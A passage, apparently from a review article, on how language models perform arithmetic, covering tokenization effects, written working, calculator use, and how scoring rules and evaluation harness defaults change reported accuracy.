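| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Spaces, padded with zeros to a fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, failure from 20 |
| Place values | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
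| Place values in scientific notation | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

They suggest the plain format failed because T5's tokenizer might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. Separating the digits helped, and labelling each with its place value helped far more. With enough training examples, however, all seven formats reached 97% or better, so the format affected how many examples the model needed to learn addition. T5 is long out of date, but the idea of marking place value in the text carried over to later experiments, including Singh and Strouse's.

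Singh and Strouse tested whether grouping digits from the left made OpenAI's models less accurate. OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so they made the tokenizer group from the right by writing commas every three digits from the right. No token contained both a digit and a comma, so each comma ended a group. They generated 90 addition problems, ten for each ordered pair of operand lengths from seven to nine digits, a range in which every number takes three tokens. Each question followed solved examples in the same format, presented as earlier turns of a chat, and the models answered with greedy decoding.

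With eight examples, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the plain sums right and 97.8% of the same sums with commas. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84.4% and 98.9%. Extra examples helped the plain format more, but a large gap remained.

Commas might also have helped GPT-3.5 for reasons other than grouping. Numbers with commas are common in ordinary text, so the familiar format might have raised accuracy. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a "#", so that 8302080 became, for example, 8#302#080. Accuracy hardly depended on the separator. Commas also lengthen the prompt and the answer, which gives the model more steps of computation. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse added spaces around the plus and equals signs, and put commas in the wrong places, as in 830,208,0. Neither change reproduced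 the gain. The misplaced commas often lowered accuracy, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding zeros at the end.

Singh and Strouse also generated a larger set of 1,300 sums in which they controlled the length of the answer. When the answer was as long as the longer operand, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them, getting 844 of 900 sums right. Many of those sums had operands of unequal length, whose digit groups do not line up. When the answer was longer than both operands, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%.

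Problems whose answer is longer than either operand can account for the whole gap in the first experiment. If the two operands have random lengths from seven to nine digits, about 23% of sums are of this kind. A model that gets 8% of those right and 94% of the others would score about 74% overall, close to the 75.6% that Singh and Strouse measured.

In these sums, GPT-3.5 wrote the first three digits of the answer correctly and then got the fourth wrong in 365 of 400 cases. The fourth digit is the one that moves into a new token when the answer grows, like the 3 in 118 · 315 · 36. The wrong values varied widely, with a slight preference for being off by one. The model's probabilities for this digit were spread almost as evenly as a random choice among ten tokens, equally so when it happened to be right. Its 8.25% accuracy is about what guessing that digit at random would give. Singh and Strouse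 take such a regular error as a sign of a systematic, if flawed, procedure. The error would be hard to explain if GPT-3.5 were loosely matching each problem to similar ones in its training text.

Most of the remaining errors also occurred at token boundaries. With commas in the numbers, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors in 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, a digit was off by one, always in the last place of a token, where a carry would arrive from the next group. The number of carries in a problem had little effect on accuracy, and the errors were at most weakly biased toward common tokens.

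Singh and Strouse also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums written without commas nearly to its level on sums written with them. They gave it solved examples that first repeated the problem with commas and then answered it. Examples that used commas only in the answer helped much less. So GPT-3.5 could convert numbers to the better format by writing them out, but it did not make that conversion internally.

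The effect persisted to varying degrees in OpenAI's next models. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 lost as much accuracy with plain digits as the March version. The gap was much smaller for the June 2023 GPT-4 and larger again for the faster GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023. Singh and Strouse suggest that bigger models can better overcome the effect of their tokenizer, but this is a guess because OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of these models. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but GPT-5 still added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

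Writing the digits in another script causes larger drops. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts besides the usual digits 0 to 9, including Bengali, Thai and Tamil. They concentrated on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average, although the models could usually convert numbers from these scripts into ordinary digits when asked only to do that. Naming the script in the prompt did not help. Listing which symbol stood for which digit helped most. In a statistical model that left out Gemini because it got so few answers right, each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%, with script, operation and prompt held fixed. Because a problem in an unfamiliar script tests several things at once, a wrong answer does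 not show that the model cannot add.

### How much of the difference comes from tokens

Comparing models that split numbers differently does not show whether the splitting matters, because the models also differ in size, training text and other ways. In *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct both split numbers into single digits, yet the Qwen model scored 90% on three-digit problems and the SmolLM2 model scored 0%, despite having more than three times as many parameters. The most likely reason is a difference in training.

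A cleaner test trains otherwise identical models from scratch and changes only the tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, using small models that learned to add three-digit numbers. A tokenizer normally determines both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them, and they wanted to separate the two effects. Training corrects a model one token at a time. If the answer 578 is three tokens, the model predicts one digit at each step and receives a separate correction for each. If 578 is a single token, the model has to produce all three digits at once, and a mistake in any digit makes the whole answer wrong.

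They trained four kinds of model, covering every combination of single-digit and whole-number tokens for the input and the output. They wrote the digits in reverse order, units first, so that each digit of the answer depended only on columns the model had already reached. With either kind of input, models that output single-digit tokens learned quickly and reliably across ten random starts, while models that output whole-number tokens did not.

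Their final scores are less tidy. Baeumel and colleagues report the accuracy of the five best versions of each kind of model.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Sums exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Among models that write whole numbers rather than single digits, switching the input to single digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the input also mattered, at least in the best runs. The GPT-3.5 experiment also suggests that the input matters, because adding commas only to the answer was not enough. But the two studies are hard to compare directly. Singh and Strouse changed the text given to a trained model, while Baeumel and colleagues changed how small models learned, using numbers short enough to fit in one token, so groups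 of digits could not misalign.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that single-digit tokens usually perform best in controlled comparisons. Developers also have to consider a model's other tasks. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tested three alternatives to standard byte pair encoding: training a model to use controlled groups of digits, representing each number with a special encoding, and replacing tokens with raw bytes. None beat the standard method when the comparison covered both arithmetic and ordinary language.

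Published comparisons rarely report how models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 gave this information for the models they tested. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently and did not mention it.

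## Direct answers, written working and calculators

A tester also has to decide what the model may do before it answers. Under the three common conditions, the model must answer directly, without written steps or tools; may write out its working first, in what researchers call a scratchpad or chain of thought; or may use a calculator or run a short program.

The same problem tests different abilities depending on how the model answers it. A direct answer tests what the model can compute while writing a few tokens. Written working tests whether it can follow a procedure over many steps without a mistake. With a calculator, the score depends on whether the model calls the tool, enters the right expression and copies the result correctly.

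### 347 × 682 with and without working

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem. If GPT-5 answers 347 × 682 directly, it writes 236654 as two tokens, 236 and 654. Long multiplication adds 600 × 347 = 208,200, 80 × 347 = 27,760 and 2 × 347 = 694. The first two products add up to 235,960, and the third takes the total past 236,000. A model that calculates the first token must therefore use all three products before it writes anything. With single-digit tokens, the model predicts the answer in six steps, but the third digit still depends on all three products.

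With written working, the model can put each piece on the page and read it back later.

| Step | Working, from right to left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 347 | 14, write 4, carry 1; 8 + 1 = 9; 6 | 694 |
| 80 × 347 | 56, write 6, carry 5; 32 + 5 = 37, write 7, carry 3; 24 + 3 = 27; add one zero | 27,760 |
| 600 × 347 | 42, write 2, carry 4; 24 + 4 = 28, write 8, carry 2; 18 + 2 = 20; add two zeros | 208,200 |
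| Add the rows | Column totals of 4, 15, 16, 16, 3 and 2, including carries | 236,654 |

Writing out the working for the product of two three-digit numbers replaces one hard prediction with 15 easy ones, nine for the products of single digits and six for the columns of addition. A mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it gets the whole product right about 86% of the time. Two ten-digit numbers need about 120 such steps, so the same model would get their product right about 30% of the time.

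*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports an error by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when prompted to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. The model wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898, even though the addition has no carries. Under exact-match scoring, it gets no credit for the correct partial products.

### The first scratchpads

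*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed letting models write out intermediate steps. The paper argued that large models struggle with long addition partly because they usually have to give the result of many steps at once. Writing the steps down lets a model do more computation on harder problems and look back at earlier results. It also shows researchers where a calculation went wrong.

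"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models were trained to answer directly, and others to write their working in a scratchpad first. The scratchpad for 29 + 57 starts with the two numbers and a carry of 0. The next line drops the units digits and records a 6 and a carry of 1, and the line after that records 86 and a carry of 0. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models solved sums of up to eight digits, while the direct-answer models failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, the direct-answer models failed completely, and the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

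Those models had trained on the scratchpad format. In June 2022, researchers at MIT CSAIL tested whether showing a scratchpad in the prompt was enough, using a version of GPT-3 trained on code. They used 100 problems for each digit count and included three solved examples in each prompt. The scratchpad did not help with ordinary addition. The researchers suggested that the model had adapted to the plain question format, and that a digit-by-digit method may not suit its tokenizer.

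With a comma between the digits, the plain examples failed completely and the scratchpad helped a great deal, although accuracy stayed below that of the plain prompt with ordinary numbers. The scratchpad worked best when it stated each digit to write and each carry, labelled the carries, and collected the answer in reverse order before turning it round. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" without examples did not help.

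A model that has learned to write out the steps may also still fail on longer numbers. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on worked additions with numbers of up to three digits. It got 100% of new sums of that size right, but only 0.06% when one of the numbers had four to seven digits, and none when both did. After further training that included shortened solutions, these last two scores rose to 14.0% and 4.8%. Llama 2 is an old model, and the training set had fewer than 3,000 sums, so this is weak evidence about current models.

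### Reasoning models on long arithmetic

Training leads many current models, known as reasoning models, to write long working before they answer, and developers often let users choose how much. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) used this setting to compare short and long working in the same models. Each model received 500 problems per task, with whole numbers and decimals of up to 15 significant digits, and the addition task included subtraction. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested.

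| Model | Reasoning | Addition, % correct | Multiplication, % correct | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 11,901 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 74.6 | 20.2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 6,921 |

Working helps multiplication far more than addition, probably because long multiplication has many more steps. It also uses many tokens, and writing more does not always improve results. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than GPT-5 but got fewer than half as many products right. On short problems, the extra working can be unnecessary. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a division for which the open model Phi-4 needed 47 tokens, while its reasoning version wrote 1,456 and checked its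 result three times, with no benefit.

Adding filler text to a prompt can also improve direct answers. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics. The model got 45% right when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the prompt put filler such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …" before the answer, a statistically significant gain. Models from before 2024 did not benefit. The filler contains no working, so the model probably uses the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text. Scores on direct-answer tests can therefore depend on how much text comes before the answer.

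### Calculators and code

In the addition study by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect up to 100 digits. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied its answer. Copying the sum of two 100-digit numbers means writing 100 or 101 tokens, because Gemini writes one token per digit.

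A good score with a calculator depends on the model using it properly. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated this skill from arithmetic by testing seven models without a calculator, with a compulsory one and with a free choice. With the calculator, four of the open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, solved almost all of a set of 1,000 problems that asked for the squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on every problem and got none right. On a set of smaller products, forcing Llama to use the calculator fixed none of its errors and made 166 correct answers wrong. The calculator was reliable, so the failure must lie in how the model called it or used its output.

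The opposite mistake, skipping a useful call, was common on word problems with large numbers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both did this often.

Cheng and colleagues also gave their four small models a calculator, to see whether they called it on the problems they could not reliably solve alone. The models called it when they did not need it, or failed to call it when they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calls, which take extra time but do little harm if the model copies the result correctly. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on only a quarter of the problems it needed help with.

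This same Llama model called the calculator every time in Wu and colleagues' test. That test used different problems and different software to describe the tool to the model and run its calls. Either difference could explain the change, so a model that reliably uses a calculator in one test may not do so in another.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test built to show when a model switches from its own arithmetic to a calculator. Its three levels run from sums like 20 + 20, through three-digit problems, to products of numbers above a billion. The stated aim is to vary only the size of the numbers, but the middle level adds division and remainders. A model that starts using the calculator there may be reacting to the operation rather than the size.

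### What a tester needs to report

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the reasoning setting, the token limit, which tools the model could use and whether it could do hidden reasoning. Each of these can change the score on the same problems.

An instruction such as "Write just the answer" controls only the visible reply. A reasoning model may first write thousands of hidden tokens. Bie and colleagues used this instruction, but their description of the setup gives no reasoning setting, so GPT-5 may have done hidden working before it answered. Even the lowest setting may leave room for some working. Kreitner and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its minimum budget of 128 thinking tokens, and it used about 100 tokens per problem, compared with 21 for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. The two "minimal" scores in the table above were therefore measured under slightly different conditions.

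The token limit affects scores because a model can reach it before finishing its working. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, asked GPT-5, with medium reasoning, to add numbers written in binary. Depending on the format of the numbers, 3% to 25% of its responses hit the limit, and the researchers marked these wrong. Most of them came at middling lengths, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew. Leaving out the unfinished responses would have raised accuracy at some lengths by as much as 58 percentage points. The higher accuracy would be too generous, since the model may well run out of tokens on the problems it finds hardest. Reporting accuracy with and without the unfinished responses would show how much the limit affects it.

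A tight limit on response length can turn a test of written working into almost a test of direct answers. Wu and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response. Squaring a 22-digit number, the average length in their hardest set, takes 22 rows of 22 or 23 digits each, or about 500 digits before the final addition. A model that uses one token per digit could not finish the school method within that limit. The models without a calculator therefore failed almost completely partly because of the setup.

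Tool use is the hardest condition to verify from outside. Kreitner and colleagues told every model not to use calculators, Python or Wolfram Alpha, but they could not check what the companies' systems did before returning an answer, so they treat the results for these closed models as upper limits. Where a tool is available, the tester should report how often the model called it, because wrong answers with and without a call point to different problems.

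### Whether arithmetic without tools still matters

For anyone who only needs correct answers, a calculator is the better choice. The code-running Gemini clearly did best in Bie and colleagues' test, and GPT-5 used nearly 9,000 tokens of working per product, while a calculator gives the answer almost at once. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or targeted training could probably fix the errors they found. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) found that passing multiplications to an outside program often gave perfect results.

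Ben Slama and Armetta prefer to train a model to write out the steps itself. They argue that outside programs add delay and raise privacy concerns, and that a model that relies on them never learns the method. Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches", and argue that sending every calculation to a tool stops a model from working with intermediate numbers internally.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, argues more practically that a model with a calculator may still do small calculations itself, especially during long reasoning, and that one wrong product can make the later steps wrong. Sato found that GPT-5.2, told to reply with only the integer, multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly but gave 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. This argument is stronger than the one about delay, which better engineering could resolve. However, it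 weakens as models call tools more reliably, and it applies mainly to the small calculations that a model is likely to attempt unaided.

Bie and colleagues test models without tools for a different reason. They use addition to study failures that are harder to measure in other tasks, because every answer is easy to check. A correct sum from a Python script would not show whether the model itself has learned to add.

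## How an answer is marked exactly right or wrong

Testers calculate the correct answer to each problem, then mark the model in one of two ways. In the generation method, the model writes a response, and a program finds the answer in it and compares it with the correct one. In the log-likelihood method, the program supplies the correct answer and checks whether the model would have written it. The choice of method, and of the rules within it, can change the same model's score by tens of points.

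### From the model's text to a score

One GPT-3 sample question is 40649 minus 78746, with the answer -38097. In the generation route, a response to it goes through six steps.

| Step | What the program does | How a correct calculation can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | Collects the tokens the model picks, usually the most probable each time | With random picks, a second run may give another answer |
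| Stop | Ends the run at an end marker, a chosen string or a token limit | With one token per digit, a limit of five tokens leaves -3809 |
| Extract | Finds the number in the response | The search rule picks up 38097 without its sign |
| Normalize | Removes commas, spaces and similar differences | -38,097 keeps its comma |
| Compare | Checks the result against the correct answer | As text, -038097 differs from -38097 |
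| Average | Turns the marks into a percentage | An unreadable response counts as a wrong one |

Stopping the output matters most for base models. When prompted with a few solved examples, a base model will often write its answer, leave a blank line and then write another question. Testers therefore end the run at a chosen string, such as a line break. Otherwise the response may contain several numbers, and the extraction rule has to choose one.

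Many testers use the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from EleutherAI, for all this. It extracts answers with search patterns, and small differences between patterns can change whether an answer is marked right. One example in EleutherAI's *Filters* matches "The answer is" and captures the digits, commas and full stops that follow. Given "The answer is 1234." it also captures the final full stop, and "1234." fails a strict comparison with "1234". Another example in the guide avoids this by requiring the last character to be a digit.

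A third pattern, in EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, accepts only digits after the phrase, so it finds no answer in "The answer is -38097". A model that subtracted perfectly and always used this phrase would be marked wrong on every problem with a negative answer, which is nearly half of GPT-3's subtraction problems. These patterns are examples for people writing their own tests, but copying one into a subtraction test would give a badly wrong score.

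Programs also differ in what they remove before comparing, even when they use the same name for the rule. Hugging Face's *Exact Match* compares the two strings unchanged unless the tester tells it to ignore something, so "1234." does not match "1234". The exact-match function in an NVIDIA evaluation package first strips spaces and punctuation, so the same response passes. Removing punctuation is risky in subtraction because Python's standard punctuation list includes the hyphen, and a program that uses that list would accept 38097 when the correct answer is -38097. Hugging Face's function also has an option to ignore numbers, which would make any two bare numbers match.

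Comparing answers as integers instead of strings removes the problem of leading zeros. Comparing them as floating-point numbers rounds long answers. Neighbouring floating-point values are at least 2,048 apart at 20 digits, so an answer that is wrong only in its last three digits will often pass.

If the model answers each problem once, the final step is to average the marks. If it answers several times, the program must first combine the results into one mark per problem. By default, the harness uses only the first response, but it can also average the marks, take the most common answer, or estimate the chance that at least one of several responses is right. These options can give very different results. For a problem that a model gets right 30% of the time, the average is 30%, but the chance of at least one right answer in eight is 94%. Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, requiring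 ten right answers out of ten.

### One set of responses under five rules

The rules disagree even on simple responses. The table marks six responses to a problem whose answer is 1234. Bie and colleagues used all six to illustrate their own rule, which deletes every comma and accepts the response if any unbroken run of digits equals the correct sum. (They pick the run with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest single-character changes, from the correct sum. That choice affects only their analysis of wrong answers.)

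| Response | Whole text equals 1234 | Same, ignoring commas | Number after "The answer is" | Bie and colleagues | 1234 anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1,234 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The answer is 1234. | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 234 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
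| 9991234000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The third rule is the version of the harness pattern that must end in a digit. It rejects the plain answer 1234 because the phrase is missing, and it misses the fifth response because "the" is lowercase. The last column is one of the simpler options in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*, the marking guide for its testing software, Inspect. It accepts 9991234000 because 1234 appears in the middle. This rule is a very weak test when the correct answer is short. The answer to "What is 17 minus 14?" is 3, so 13, 30 and -3 would all pass.

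Marking errors can be false positives or false negatives. A false negative is a correct answer marked wrong, like "1 234" in every column. Bie and colleagues' rule would also reject 1.234, the usual German way to write 1,234, because the full stop splits it into two runs of digits.

A false positive is a wrong answer marked right, like the response whose final answer is 9999. If a rule accepts any matching number, false positives become more likely as the response contains more numbers. Under such a rule, a response that listed every whole number from 0 to 198 would score 100% on two-digit addition. A model that only repeated the question would get about 4% on GPT-3's two-digit multiplication, from the problems where one of the numbers being multiplied is 0 or 1. Repeating the question cannot succeed on Bie and colleagues' sums, because neither operand is ever 0 and so the sum never equals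 either of them.

A digits-only rule does the most harm in subtraction because it discards the sign. Depending on how the program stores the correct answer, the rule would either reject every negative answer or accept answers that are missing the minus sign. Accepting them would have hidden the main weakness that Jobanputra and colleagues found in OLMo-2-32B.

Bie and colleagues' lenient marking suits their argument that strong models fail at long addition, because it is less likely to count a correct answer as wrong. Formatting could still cause some marking errors of this kind, but more than half of each model's wrong answers fit one of two recognisable calculation errors, which stray spaces would not produce. A paper that claims a model succeeds needs a stricter rule, such as accepting only the final number.

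Testers can also count the responses that the program could not read. Inspect marks them wrong but labels the reason, distinguishing an empty response from one in which the search pattern found nothing. If a model scores 40% and another 30% of its responses were unreadable, the tester should check the search pattern before drawing conclusions about the model's arithmetic.

### Giving the model the correct answer

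The log-likelihood method avoids extraction. The harness appends the correct answer to the prompt and runs the model once over the whole text. According to EleutherAI's *Metrics*, a problem with a single supplied answer scores 1 if the model rated each token of that answer the most probable at its position, and 0 otherwise.

The name is slightly misleading, because the mark depends on whether each token of the answer ranks first, not on its probability. Suppose the answer 1053 consists of the tokens 105 and 3. If the model gives each a probability of 0.4 and no other token is more likely, the answer is marked right, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.16. If the model gives 105 a probability of 0.49 and another token 0.51, the answer is marked wrong, even if the 3 is then almost certain.

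If every token of the correct answer ranks first, greedy decoding would produce that answer. The greedy decoding and log-likelihood routes therefore agree on most bare answers. When they disagree, it is because of something the log-likelihood route leaves out.

Checking whether each token of the supplied answer is the model's top choice allows only one way of writing the answer. A model that would write 1,053 with a comma starts with the token 1, but the supplied answer starts with 105, so the model is marked wrong at the first token. A model whose top choice is "The", as the start of "The answer is 1053", is also marked wrong. Normalization cannot help because the model has written nothing to normalize. Solved examples in the prompt reduce these failures by showing the expected format, so the failures probably lower zero-shot scores most.

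Occasionally an answer can fail even when its text matches the correct answer. A tokenizer has one standard way of splitting 1053, but a model could in principle produce it as the tokens 1 and 053. The generation route would accept that answer, but the log-likelihood route would not.

The second omission favours the model, because the check ends at the last digit of the supplied answer. Suppose a model that reads and writes single digits is asked for 98 plus 45, which is 143. If its top choices are 1, 4 and 3, it passes, even if its next choice would be 0. In the generation route, it would then have written 1430 and failed. Bie and colleagues found that some models often wrote answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, sometimes running to thousands of digits. Any of these that began with the correct digits would have passed a log-likelihood test.

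A tester can close this gap by adding a line break to the end of the supplied answer, so that the model has to stop there to be marked right. However, a model that would have written a full stop after 143 is then marked wrong, even though its answer is correct.

The harness can mark the GPT-3 problems by either route. EleutherAI's copy stores each problem as a prompt and one fixed completion, which the harness can either supply as the answer or compare with an answer the model generates. The "output_type" line in the task's configuration file sets the route. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, a task without that line uses generation. Anyone comparing two published scores on these problems should check this line first.

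Scoring by log-likelihood is fast because it needs one run of the model per problem instead of one per token. But it requires the model's probabilities for text the model did not write, which companies that sell access to chat models often do not provide. It also cannot mark written working, because there is no single correct text to supply.

### Choosing among four options

Log-likelihoods can also be used to score multiple-choice problems. The program supplies several possible answers and counts the problem as correct if the model gives the right one the highest probability. *ArithMark 2.0*, a generated test for base models, has 2,500 problems of this kind. One is (16 / 4) + 44, with the choices 52, 53, 68 and 48.

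ArithMark's test is much easier than a free answer. In the single-answer version of the log-likelihood method, every token of the correct answer has to be the model's most likely next token, while in ArithMark the correct answer only has to score higher than three alternatives. A model that has worked out only the last digit of the answer to the sample problem can rule out 52 and 53, and a rough estimate then rules out 68.

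Guessing also scores 25%, far more than it would in a free-answer test. The best fixed guess for GPT-3's two-digit addition is 99, which is right 1% of the time. For three-digit addition it is 999, which is right 0.1% of the time. Always answering 0 in two-digit multiplication scores 2%.

| Model | All problems, % | One operation, % | Two operations, % | Three operations, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
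| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.1 | 97.4 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 66.1 | 89.4 | 49.3 | 33.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 36.7 | 34.5 | 44.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.9 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 23.6 |

ArithMark's list covers 31 small open models, some of them years old. With 2,500 problems, random guessing would score between about 23.3% and 26.7% in 95 of 100 tests. Twelve of the models, including GPT-2, score in that range, so their overall scores give no evidence of arithmetic ability.

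Multiple-choice scores can be corrected for guessing. A model that solves a share k of the problems and guesses at random among four options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. By this formula, the 50% that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored on problems with three operations corresponds to solving a third of them. The true share is probably lower, because a model that can rule out one or two options on a problem it can't solve does better than random guessing.

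Of the 24 models that scored under 40% overall, 22 did better on problems with two operations than on problems with one. Longer calculations are unlikely to be easier for these models, so the wrong options on the two-operation problems are probably easier to spot for some reason that has little to do with arithmetic, such as the size of the numbers or how common they are in ordinary text.

Shorter options can also have a false advantage. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower values. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes this as a bias towards short options, and with numbers it can rule out an option entirely. Suppose the options include 10 and 105, and the model uses single-digit tokens. The probability of 105 is the probability of 10 multiplied by the probability that a 5 comes next, so it can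 never be higher than that of 10, and the model cannot choose 105 however well it adds.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces the bias, but the result then depends on the tokenizer. The harness can also divide by the number of characters, which avoids this problem. ArithMark uses the undivided total, which is fair when all four options have the same length, as they do in the sample problem.

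A good multiple-choice score does not guarantee that a model can produce the answer itself. SmolLM2-1.7B picked the right option on 89% of the one-operation problems, while its instruction-trained version scored 0% on the three-digit problems in *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*. This is only a loose comparison, because the problems and the versions of the model differ. For a cleaner check, the harness can also record whether greedy decoding would have written the right option for each multiple-choice problem.

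### What a paper has to report

If the tester does not make these choices, software defaults determine many of them. The table lists the defaults in EleutherAI's harness that most affect an arithmetic score.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Route | Generation |
| Marking rule for generated text | None; the tester has to choose one |
| Solved examples | 0 |
| Text between question and answer | One space |
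| Text between solved examples | One blank line |
| Responses per problem | 1 |
| Mark when there are several responses | That of the first response |

Naming the harness is therefore not enough to make a score reproducible. For the generation route, a paper needs to give the decoding rule, the strings that end a response, the token limit, the extraction pattern, the characters removed before comparison, and whether the program compared text or integers. For the log-likelihood route, it needs to give the exact answer text supplied to the model, including any space before the number or line break after it. For either route, it also needs to give the task version, because EleutherAI asks for a new version number whenever a change to a task affects its results.

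The exact prompt also belongs on the list, because options in the harness change the text the model receives. According to EleutherAI's *Task Class*, the harness can add a system instruction, wrap the question in a model's chat format, and present the solved examples either as separate conversation turns or as one long message.

In EleutherAI's *arithmetic* data, each of the ten GPT-3 tasks has a single set of 2,000 problems, so the solved examples come from the same set as the questions unless the tester supplies others. A paper should state how it chose its examples and confirm that no question appeared among the examples shown with it.

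Publishing the raw responses is better than any description of the marking rule, because a reader who doubts the marking can then apply a different rule without running the model again. The harness can apply several extraction rules to the same responses and report a separate score for each, and Inspect can mark saved responses again under a new rule.

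## Partial credit, and whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly

Exact match marks both 9725 and 12 as wrong when the correct answer is 9724. Neither answer is useful to someone who needs the sum, but a researcher who wants to know how close the model came needs a finer score. Since 2022, researchers have also used finer scores to debate whether language models gain arithmetic ability suddenly at a certain size or only appear to because of all-or-nothing scoring.

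### Scoring a wrong answer

Per-digit accuracy is the share of the correct answer's digits that the model got right, position by position. The scorer first has to line up the model's answer with the correct one. In *Number Cookbook*, a benchmark of basic number skills, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) align whole numbers from the last digit and count missing digits as errors. An extra digit does not lower the score in their worked example, but they report the difference in length separately.

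Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the correct one. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) normalizes this distance to compare answers of different lengths. If the longer of the two numbers has m digits and the edit distance is e, the normalized edit similarity is (m − e)/m, which runs from 0 to 1.

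Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the correct answer. Bolton and colleagues write it as |ŷ − y|/y, where y is the correct answer and ŷ is the model's answer.

The table shows scores for five wrong answers to 4237 + 5487 = 9724, a sum from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

| Answer | Mistake | Per-digit accuracy | Edit distance | Normalized edit similarity | Relative error |
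|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9725 | Last digit off by one | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01% |
| 9624 | Forgotten carry into the hundreds | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 1.03% |
| 2724 | Wrong first digit | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 72% |
| 972 | Last digit missing | 0% | 1 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 9700 | Correct only to the nearest hundred | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25% |

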